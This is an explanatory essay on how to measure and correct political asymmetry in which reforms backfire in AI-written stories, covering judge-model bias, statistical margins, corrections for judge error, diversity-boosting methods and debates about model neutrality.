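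Poor execution is the hardest case to code fairly. If reading gets worse because the city never trained its new teachers, a supporter of smaller classes may say the city botched a good idea, while an opponent may say the idea failed. Supporters of vouchers can make the same excuse for their own reform. The simplest solution is to give botched execution its own code, then calculate the backfire rate with and without those stories. If the asymmetry gap appears in only one version, it depends on whether botched execution counts as backfire.

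Morals are harder to code than outcomes. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) points out that people can draw different lessons from the same story depending on their culture and values. Coders should therefore record morals stated by the narrator or a character separately from morals they infer themselves.

### Checking the judge model

Generating 25 texts in each of four genres for each of the two reading reforms would produce 200 texts, and 40 such pairs of reforms would produce 8,000. A judge model would have to code most of them, so people must first check its work.

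*StoryScope* compared its judge model's answers with those of two human annotators. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judge scored 0.91 with one annotator and 0.77 with the other, while the annotators scored 0.74 with each other. But the annotators checked only 12 stories, and their 240 answers covered many different questions about plot, character and setting. A judge could score well across all these questions and still be bad at recognising a backfire. *StoryScope* also found that the judge answered 95% of questions when asked about one aspect of a story at a time, compared with 68% when asked about everything at once.

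Political judgements can be much less reliable. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three people and a panel of three judge models rated how far 100 texts leaned left or right, and the two groups' average ratings correlated at only 0.626. This is one reason to ask the judge what happened to the children's reading rather than whether the story is biased.

The judge may still treat the two sides differently. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) tested four models that classified 200 Austrian policy statements on immigration as positive, negative or neutral. Adding the Green Party's name to a statement made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call it positive, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's name made them 17.2 points more likely to call it negative. Human coders had also responded to those two names, but only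 the models responded to the names of the centre-left and centre-right parties. The experiment shows that a party's name can change a judge's answer about the same text, although the models are now old and the name can be real evidence about what an ambiguous statement means.

Hiding party names helps, but a judge reading about vouchers can still tell which political side favors them. A researcher could adapt the Austrian experiment by swapping vouchers and smaller classes in short summaries of the stories. If the judge codes "reading got worse because the new classes lost their best teachers" as a backfire when the summary is about smaller classes, it should do the same when the summary is about vouchers.

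The researcher should also hide whether a person or a model wrote each text. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) examines how judges' scores for a text change with the author's name. It reports an earlier result in which Claude scored one text 0.77 higher when the label named a rival model.

There is also evidence that judges do not consistently favour particular groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) compared three models with human annotators on four tasks. The annotators' demographics had little to do with how often the models agreed with them. Agreement was lowest on texts that people themselves disagreed about. If the same holds for backfires, judges would have trouble mostly with vague stories, which would still distort the gap if a model wrote more vaguely about one side's reforms.

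Left-wing and right-wing human coders should each code a random sample of texts about both sides' reforms, without seeing one another's answers or the judge model's. The researcher can then compare the model's answers with each group's and calculate the model's errors separately for left-wing and right-wing reforms. If the two groups disagree about what counts as a backfire, no judge model can settle the question, and the researcher should report both sets of results.

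### Rates, gaps and baselines

Researchers can calculate the backfire rate and the asymmetry gap from the codes. A third measure, the excess, is the model's rate or gap minus that of human writers given the same prompts.

Human writing is the right baseline for fiction about an invented city, because there is no real outcome to compare the stories with. *StoryScope* cites earlier work by Nina Beguš, who compared AI stories with stories she had collected from people online. For a test of backfires, the writers should include equal numbers from the left and the right, and each should see only one prompt, so that nobody notices that the prompts are paired and tries to be even-handed. They would also have to write without AI, which is hard to enforce online.

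Real outcomes are the better baseline when a history or explainer describes a real, well-evaluated reform, because the researcher can check the text against the evidence. A model that describes a successful reading programme as a backfire is wrong, even if journalists often make the same error. Good evaluations are scarce, so this baseline would cover only part of the sample. For a news feature about a real reform, both baselines are useful, since the text may be inaccurate and still resemble ordinary journalism.

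A model that matches human writers can still be politically slanted, because the writers may lean to one side themselves. The model adds to that lean only if it goes further than they do.

### A worked example

Suppose a researcher picks 40 left-coded and 40 right-coded reforms and has the model write 25 short stories about each. The judge finds a backfire in 310 of the 1,000 stories about left-coded reforms and 240 of the 1,000 about right-coded ones. The backfire rates are 31% and 24%, so the asymmetry gap is 7 percentage points.

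If all 2,000 stories were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be

1.96 × √(0.31 × 0.69 / 1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000) = 0.039,

or 3.9 points. The gap would then lie between about 3 and 11 points, and the researcher could conclude that the model makes left-coded reforms backfire more often.

But the stories aren't independent. If the model tends to write that vouchers fail, its 25 stories about vouchers repeat much of the same information. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of texts per reform and ρ is the correlation between texts about the same reform. If ρ is 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 0.2 × 24 = 5.8, so the 25 stories carry about as much information as four independent ones. The margin grows by the square root of 5.8, from 3.9 points to 9.4. The gap could then be from about −2 to 16 points, so the model may have no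 lean.

An adjustment of this size is realistic. Miller found that the correct margin of error for one reading test, which asked many questions about each passage, was about three times the naive one. Didenko and colleagues also identify pooling repeated answers as a basic mistake in tests of models. The narrow margin would be about right only if the researcher cared about just these 80 reforms.

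Adding reforms reduces the margin much faster than adding stories about the same ones. The following margins keep the two backfire rates and the correlation unchanged:

| Reforms per side | Stories per reform | Stories per side | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | 9.4 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 8.9 |
| 160 | 25 | 4,000 | 4.7 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 5.2 |

With 40 reforms per side, even an unlimited number of stories would leave a margin of 8.7 points. Spreading the original 1,000 stories over 200 reforms would nearly halve the margin. Finding that many good pairs would be difficult, since Phan and colleagues' test used only 50.

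A researcher should calculate how many reforms the test needs before starting. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes this kind of calculation. In this example, an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7 points would require about 150 reforms per side with 25 stories each, or about 230 per side with five stories each. Didenko and colleagues cite a standard minimum of about 50 clusters for the usual adjustments to work, so 40 pairs would fall short. For small tests, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends a Bayesian model that includes the clusters.

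The 9.4-point margin assumes that results for the two reforms in a pair are unrelated. Miller recommends calculating the difference within each pair and averaging those differences, which narrows the margin if the two results tend to rise and fall together. They could do so if the model's stories tend to show attempts to fix schools failing, whatever the reform. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be 6.7 points, just small enough to exclude zero. But if its stories lean against rent control, adoption may fail and abolition succeed. That would be a negative correlation, and at −0.5 the margin would widen to 11.5 points.

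Now suppose human writers make 28% of the left-coded reforms and 23% of the right-coded ones backfire. Their gap is 5 points, so the model's excess gap is 2 points. With five human stories per reform and the same correlation, the human gap would also have a margin of error of about 11 points, so a 2-point excess would be far too small to distinguish from zero.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

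The judge's errors also affect the gap. Suppose human coders find that it has a sensitivity of 85%, meaning that it recognises 85% of real backfires, and a specificity of 95%, meaning that it correctly rejects 95% of other texts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that epidemiologists developed for imperfect medical tests:

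true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For left-coded reforms, this gives (0.31 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.80, or 32.5%. For right-coded reforms, it gives about 23.8%. The judge's errors had shrunk the measured gap, so correcting for them raises it from 7 to about 8.8 points. But the correction also divides the margin by 0.80, raising it from 9.4 to about 11.7 points, so the evidence against a gap of zero is no stronger than before.

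Even that margin is calculated as if the error rates were known. If coders estimated them separately for each side from 200 stories, half of them with backfires, Lee and colleagues' method would widen the margin to about 13.4 points. Because most stories in the example don't have backfires, the judge's false alarms contribute more to this uncertainty than its missed backfires, so coders should check somewhat more stories without backfires than with them.

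Separate estimates are worth the extra work because a shared correction can give the wrong answer. Suppose the judge's specificity is 95% for right-coded reforms but 85% for left-coded ones, meaning it more often reports failure where there was none in stories about the left's reforms. The corrected left-coded rate is then (0.31 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.70, or about 22.9%, which is slightly below the right-coded rate of 23.8%, so the judge's errors account for the whole gap.

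This kind of reversal has happened with real data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A different method that calibrated each model separately correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler advises researchers to report the judge's error rates for each group and to weaken their conclusions when the rates are poor or clearly different.

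A model judge may make unequal errors on left-leaning and right-leaning texts. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. Chatterjee (2026), in *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, used models' labels to estimate how an article's tone affects its perceived politics. The labels could be reliable for detecting an effect and its direction, but untrained judges regularly exaggerated its size. Recognising a backfire is a different task from recognising ideology, so these studies don't show which way a judge would err.

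### Refusals, repeated tests and other countries

Refusals can make it look as if the plots differ. Suppose the model writes all 1,000 stories about left-coded reforms but refuses 200 of the 1,000 requests about right-coded ones, and that 310 left-coded and 240 right-coded stories contain backfires, as before. Counting refusals as texts without a backfire gives a gap of 7 points. Leaving them out raises the right-coded rate to 30% (240 of 800) and shrinks the gap to 1 point. The researcher should report both figures, along with the refusal rate for each side. Refusals may be rare, since there was no issue among Röttger and colleagues' 212 on which GPT-4o-mini refused most neutral requests.

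Evasive stories cause a similar problem. A model that ends every story on the day the school scheme starts would have a backfire rate and a gap of zero, but only because its stories stop before the outcome. Reporting the share of open endings would reveal this, much as Phan and colleagues' helpfulness score reveals hedging.

Repeated testing can also produce a false result. A researcher who tests five models in four genres has 20 gaps to compare. Even if no model had any lean, there would be a 64% chance that at least one gap would appear statistically significant at the usual 5% level, assuming the results were independent. The researcher should name the main comparison in advance and adjust the others for the number of tests. *evalci* can make this adjustment automatically.

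Results from one country may not apply to another. A voucher scheme may be associated with the right in the United States and uncontroversial elsewhere, so translating the American prompts isn't enough. Each country needs its own list of reforms, and local people from both political sides need to check the pairs and code some of the stories. A Norwegian result could differ from an American one because the model writes differently in Norwegian, or because Norwegians argue about different reforms. Giving the model the Norwegian reforms in English as well would help separate the two explanations.

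## Ways to correct a slanted default

A researcher who ran such a test might find that the model's plots vary too little or that it treats the two political sides unequally, and these faults need different remedies. Suppose the prompts ask for stories about a state that wants to reduce burglary. In half of them, the state sends addicted burglars to drug treatment instead of prison, a left-coded reform in the United States. In the other half, it lengthens prison sentences, a right-coded one. If each reform increases burglary in 90% of its stories, the asymmetry gap is zero, but nearly all the stories end the same way. If treatment backfires in 60% of its stories and longer sentences in 20%, the outcomes vary more, but the gap is 40 points.

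More varied stories would narrow the gap between the two backfire rates only if their outcomes varied too. Varying only the setting would leave both rates unchanged. Making outcomes less predictable would pull each rate towards 50%. The rates of 60% and 20% might become 55% and 35%, which would halve the gap but raise the average backfire rate from 40% to 45%.

### Asking for several stories at once

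Zhang and colleagues found that raters favour typical text even among equally correct answers. They explain this with older findings from psychology that people tend to like what they have met before and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. Correctness limits the effect of familiarity on factual questions, but many different stories can be equally good, so familiarity decides which one raters prefer. Raters' taste may not be the only cause of narrow output. *Sample What You Say* (2026) also lists sharpening, in which training concentrates a model's output on answers it was already likely to give.

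Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which changes only the prompt. The user asks for five stories instead of one, each with an estimated probability, and tells the model to draw them at random from all possible answers or only from the unlikely ones. They reason that the most typical reply to a request for one story is a stereotyped story, while a request for several with probabilities typically produces a range similar to the one the model learned in pre-training. When the researchers asked for US states in the ordinary way, models kept naming a few, such as California and Texas. But when asked for states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text.

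In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from ordinary prompting, as measured by software that compares the meanings of texts. Given the opening "Without a goodbye", ordinary prompting produced three stories in which a woman called Elara vanishes from her partner's bed. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, the last star in the universe going out, and a DJ who collapses in the middle of a dance.

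Human raters saw a smaller difference. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), pairs of stories scored 2.74 with ordinary prompting, 2.76 when the model listed several stories and 3.06 with verbalized sampling. For jokes the scores were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so most of that improvement came from asking for a list rather than from the probabilities.

Later tests of verbalized sampling gave mixed results. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it about as good as asking for many answers, or worse. In one comparison on simple questions, GPT-4o's first 100 answers covered 87% of the possible ones with verbalized sampling and 93% without it. *Creative Priming* (2026) tested it against a method in which a second model supplies varied creative cues. Verbalized sampling produced more diverse answers from all four models tested, but a judge gave the two GPT models lower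 marks for quality than with ordinary prompting (85.2 against 89.7 for GPT-5.4). Combining the two methods gave the best overall creativity scores. *Gacha Decoding* (2026) reports that without an instruction about length, verbalized sampling produced single-sentence stories, which leave little room for a reform to take effect and go wrong.

Users can combine verbalized sampling with a higher temperature, which Zhang and colleagues found improved the trade-off between diversity and quality in poems. But *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) suggests that changing how the software picks each token is unlikely, alone, to add much variety at the level of the narrative. Developers with access to a model's weights can also restore some of its layers to their pre-training state. *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026) found that this added variety even with verbalized sampling,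 though it tested open-ended questions, not stories.

None of this removes a slant that was already present after pre-training. In the invented example about rent control, preference training widened the asymmetry gap from 10 points to about 20. If verbalized sampling restored the base model's proportions perfectly, the gap would still be 10 points. Drawing only unlikely answers could even reverse the slant. If a model usually writes stories in which drug treatment fails and longer prison sentences succeed, its unlikely stories are the ones with the opposite outcomes.

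### Choosing the plot in advance

A more direct approach is to specify the plot in the prompt. In 2024, Tian and colleagues had a model outline each story before writing it. When the model had to mark a point of no return, a major setback and a climax in the outline, annotators ranked the story the most suspenseful of three versions 48% of the time, compared with 8% for the story from a plain outline. The third version used setbacks and climaxes written by people. Annotators liked these stories only about as much as those with the model's own turning points, apparently because the human-written events sometimes made the plot illogical.

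Tian and colleagues also told GPT-4 which story arc to follow, how many rises and falls to include, and how the hero should start and finish. Annotators judged these sets of stories more diverse than sets from plain outlines 68% of the time and less diverse 23%. But GPT-4 produced the requested arc only 54% of the time on average, and only 33% of the time when asked for a gradual fall. Newer models follow instructions much better, though one that tends strongly toward happy endings might still soften a disaster.

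The developer of a writing app could use this approach to correct both faults, although nobody seems to have tried it with stories about reform. Before each story, ordinary software would draw the outcome at random and put it in the prompt. Somebody would have to choose the odds, which would be the same for both sides' reforms. If the odds of backfiring were one in four, about 25% of each side's reforms would backfire, provided the model followed the prompt equally well for both sides. The draw should happen outside the model because models are poor at producing outcomes in stated proportions. *Sample What You Say* trains them to do so, and points out that restoring diversity isn't enough, because a model with varied outputs can still miss the target proportions.

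### Rewarding variety during training

In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026) rewarded variety during training. Their model writes a group of stories for each prompt, and a judge model sorts them by genre, style and tone. A story gets a higher reward if its categories each make up close to an even share of the group, and if its characters and places have names that the other stories don't use. Only stories that meet a minimum standard of quality receive the reward for variety. On two small open models, the method raised measures of diversity by more than 9% on average compared with alternative approaches.

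That reward doesn't depend on how a story turns out, so a hundred stories in different genres could all show drug treatment failing. A researcher could add the outcome as another category. With ten stories and five possible outcomes, an even spread would be two stories for each outcome, so every reform would backfire 20% of the time and the gap would disappear. But in the model's stories, even a reform with an excellent record would backfire as often as it succeeded.

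The alternative is to aim for the mix of stories that people write. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write stories and a second, called a discriminator, to tell those stories from human ones using short descriptions of their plot, style and tone. The writing model's reward was a judge's verdict on whether its story was better than a human one, multiplied by the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a human wrote it. If the writing model overuses a plot, the discriminator learns to recognise it and the reward falls.

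With this method, the share of the model's stories that a judge preferred to human ones rose from 2% to 22%, and the mix of features stayed fairly close to the human mix. Training on the judge's verdict alone raised that share slightly more but made over half of the stories ominous, compared with 10% of human stories, so training on a judge's preferences can make a model's default gloomy as well as cheerful.

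A model trained to match the mix of human stories would also learn any political slant in them. The human stories in this experiment came from Reddit, where people post stories in response to one another's prompts. If those writers made drug treatment backfire more often than longer prison sentences, the discriminator would learn to penalise a model whose stories made both reforms backfire equally often.

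In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) put human stories directly into the training. For each prompt, the open model Qwen3.5-9B wrote five stories, and the researchers added a published human story as the sixth. A judge scored all six, and the training made the model more likely to write stories that scored above the average of its own five. The human story usually scored higher than the model's stories, so the model could learn from it even when its own five scored about the same.

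The trained model scored 52.1 on the researchers' scale of story quality, compared with 18.5 before training and 49.7 after the same training without human stories. The human stories therefore account for only a small part of the gain, though they helped more with very long stories. Because predictable plots are only one of many faults the scale penalises, a higher total doesn't show that endings became more varied.

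Using human-written stories as an anchor also helps only if the reward model, which scores answers during training, rates their quality correctly. *StoryAlign* (2026) found that existing reward models often rate model-written stories above human ones. A reward model with that bias would push the model being trained away from the human examples, and possibly further into the tidy plots that *StoryScope* found.

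### Training a model to treat both sides alike

Phan and colleagues used paired prompts to show that leading models treat opposing subjects unequally, and they also developed a remedy called Political Consistency Training. They tested it on Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, with about 1,000 prompts. Half the prompts were meant to make the model's rhetoric more balanced, and the other half to make the model more helpful.

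For each topic in the rhetoric half, the researchers first generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning sample answer. A judge model compares each new answer with these samples and rates it from 1 (left) to 5 (right). The midpoint earns the highest reward. The judge also scores how helpful the answer is, because a model can easily reach the midpoint by saying nothing definite. For the other half of the prompts, a separate judge scores helpfulness from 0 (answers such as refusals) to 5 (direct and thoughtful help).

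On the rhetoric prompts, the training multiplies the reward for balance by the reward for helpfulness. If each reward ran from 0 to 1 and the training added them, a perfectly balanced but useless answer would get 1, the same as a perfectly helpful but completely slanted one. Multiplying them gives both answers 0, so the model gets a high reward only when its answer is both balanced and helpful.

| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency | Average |
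|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3-14B after the training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 78.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 51.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with system prompt | 50.8% | 52.4% | 51.6% |

After training, Qwen3-14B beat every leading model in the comparison on both scores. Part of this gain could be specific to the evaluation, because the training and evaluation judges, though different models, used the same list of rhetorical techniques. The rise from 82% to 98% on Anthropic's even-handedness test, which has very different prompts, is better evidence that the improvement is general. The model still showed considerable slant. If the score counts slight bias as half, 61.5% means the judge found bias in at least 38% of pairs.

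A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation, is a remedy that is much easier to apply. Phan and colleagues added the one Anthropic publishes for Claude Opus 4.7, which includes instructions to be even-handed. The model's rhetoric became more consistent, raising its Sentiment Consistency score by 11.5 points, but many fully helpful answers became only partly helpful, so the average of the consistency and helpfulness scores barely changed. The researchers conclude that prompting can't replace training. But that average gives the two scores equal weight, and someone who cares mainly about slant could reasonably call the result an improvement. Some users may also want the hedging that lowers the helpfulness score.

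The midpoint used in training is only as fair as the sample answers it is based on. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote those samples and also judged the trained model's answers. If its left-leaning samples were more extreme than its right-leaning ones, the midpoint would be left of centre, and the model would learn to treat that position as balanced. Phan and colleagues audited the samples but did not try any written by people. Their evaluation topics come from American and Western politics. The method also covers only single questions and answers, so it could miss a slant that develops over a long conversation.

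They did not test the method on plots, and copying it directly would probably make stories worse. For a story about drug treatment, the two samples might be one in which burglary halves and one in which it doubles. The midpoint would be a story in which treatment helps some burglars, fails others and leaves burglary about where it was. A model that learned to earn the highest reward every time would write this story about both sides' reforms, with no asymmetry gap and no variety. An essay can present two views fairly, but a story usually has to end one way, so balance has to come from the whole collection, and the reward would need to depend on backfire rates across many stories about each side's reforms.

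### What neutrality requires

People disagree about what a corrected model should aim for. Suppose drug treatment reduced burglary in 60% of good trials and longer sentences did so in 30%. If the aim is to treat the two reforms equally, both should succeed equally often in the model's writing. If the aim is accuracy, drug treatment should succeed twice as often. If the aim is to do what the user wants, a novelist who asks for a story in which drug treatment fails should get one, regardless of the trial results.

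These aims conflict less when each applies to a different kind of request. As with the choice of baseline, accuracy should come first in a policy explainer and equal treatment in an open-ended story about an invented state. If the user asks for a particular ending, the model should write that ending. Requests that fall between these types are harder, such as a historical novel about a real reform, where readers may take the outcome as fact.

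Phan and colleagues say that their training adjusts only positions on which left and right disagree and leaves consensus positions alone. They acknowledge that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. As an alternative, they suggest aiming for the conclusions of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people who deliberate and then recommend a policy.

In *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, Thilo Hagendorff argues that developers shouldn't try to remove the lean. Developers train models to be harmless, helpful and honest. He argues that avoiding harm and treating people fairly are central to liberal morality, while developers' guidelines leave out values that conservatives also stress, such as loyalty, authority and sanctity. An honest model will also follow the scientific consensus on subjects such as climate change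 and vaccines, which people on the far right reject more often. He concludes that a well-trained model must lean left, and that correcting the lean would make it less honest or more harmful.

The argument is convincing where the facts are settled. A vaccine explainer that gave half its space to claims of failure would be inaccurate, even if it looked balanced. But developers chose to omit loyalty and authority, and they could choose differently. Hagendorff himself describes what a right-wing alignment might emphasise.

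Phan and colleagues' results also count against the idea that a slant is inevitable, because they show that developers can change how far a model leans. They placed models on a scale of policy preferences on which Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Mitt Romney 9.5. Their training moved Qwen3-14B from −8.1 to −5.0 while making it more helpful, and Grok 4.3 scored 3.0 without that training. The scale is rough, because another language model simulated the politicians' preferences, and the results don't show whether the training made the model less honest.

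Hagendorff's argument also has little bearing on plots, because neither honesty nor avoiding harm determines whether longer prison sentences reduce burglary in an invented state. Phan and colleagues distinguish holding a view from being biased. Someone who dislikes all animals, for example, isn't biased against cats. Likewise, a model with left-leaning opinions could treat left-wing and right-wing reforms alike in its stories.

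Developers' guidelines combine the three aims. Meta said in 2025 that it wanted its Llama models to "articulate both sides of a contentious issue". OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, sets an objective point of view as the default, with attention to different views in proportion to the evidence for them. Under the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude should be even-handed and factually accurate, prefer neutral terms and make the best case for most viewpoints when a user requests it.

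In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "woke AI" directing federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. That December the White House budget office issued guidance telling agencies to put these principles into their contracts. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma and names none from the right, so critics can fairly question its neutrality. It does not cover the models companies offer the public. Neither the order nor the developers' guidelines appear to address how often a fictional reform should fail.

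### The cost to satire and tragedy

Evening out how often reforms backfire could make a model's fiction duller. If treatment backfires in 30% of a model's stories about it and longer prison sentences backfire in 10% of theirs, a developer could close the gap by lowering the first rate to 10%, raising the second to 30% or bringing both to 20%. Lowering the first rate may be easiest to defend in public, since few people complain that a story was too kind to a reform, but it would also remove many of the model's tragedies. A reformer who ruins the people she meant to help is a strong tragic figure, and GPT-4, at least, already wrote too few unhappy endings.

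One of Tian and colleagues' annotators complained that characters never faced real risk and that talking or a community effort resolved most conflicts. In another comment, an annotator praised a story in which a man follows a mysterious woman through a burning manor, expecting her to lead him to safety, but she leads him to his death. A developer who trained a model to avoid reversals would lose apolitical endings like this one.

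Satire poses a different problem because it is meant to be unfair. Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal*, for example, doesn't set out the landlords' side of the case. Someone who asks for a satire on longer prison sentences wants the minister who introduced them to look ridiculous, and a paragraph about deterrence would weaken the satire. To treat users equally, the model should write an equally sharp satire on drug treatment for someone who asks for one. A judge model that reads one satire at a time can't check whether the two are equally sharp, and if its reward favours balance, it will penalise both.
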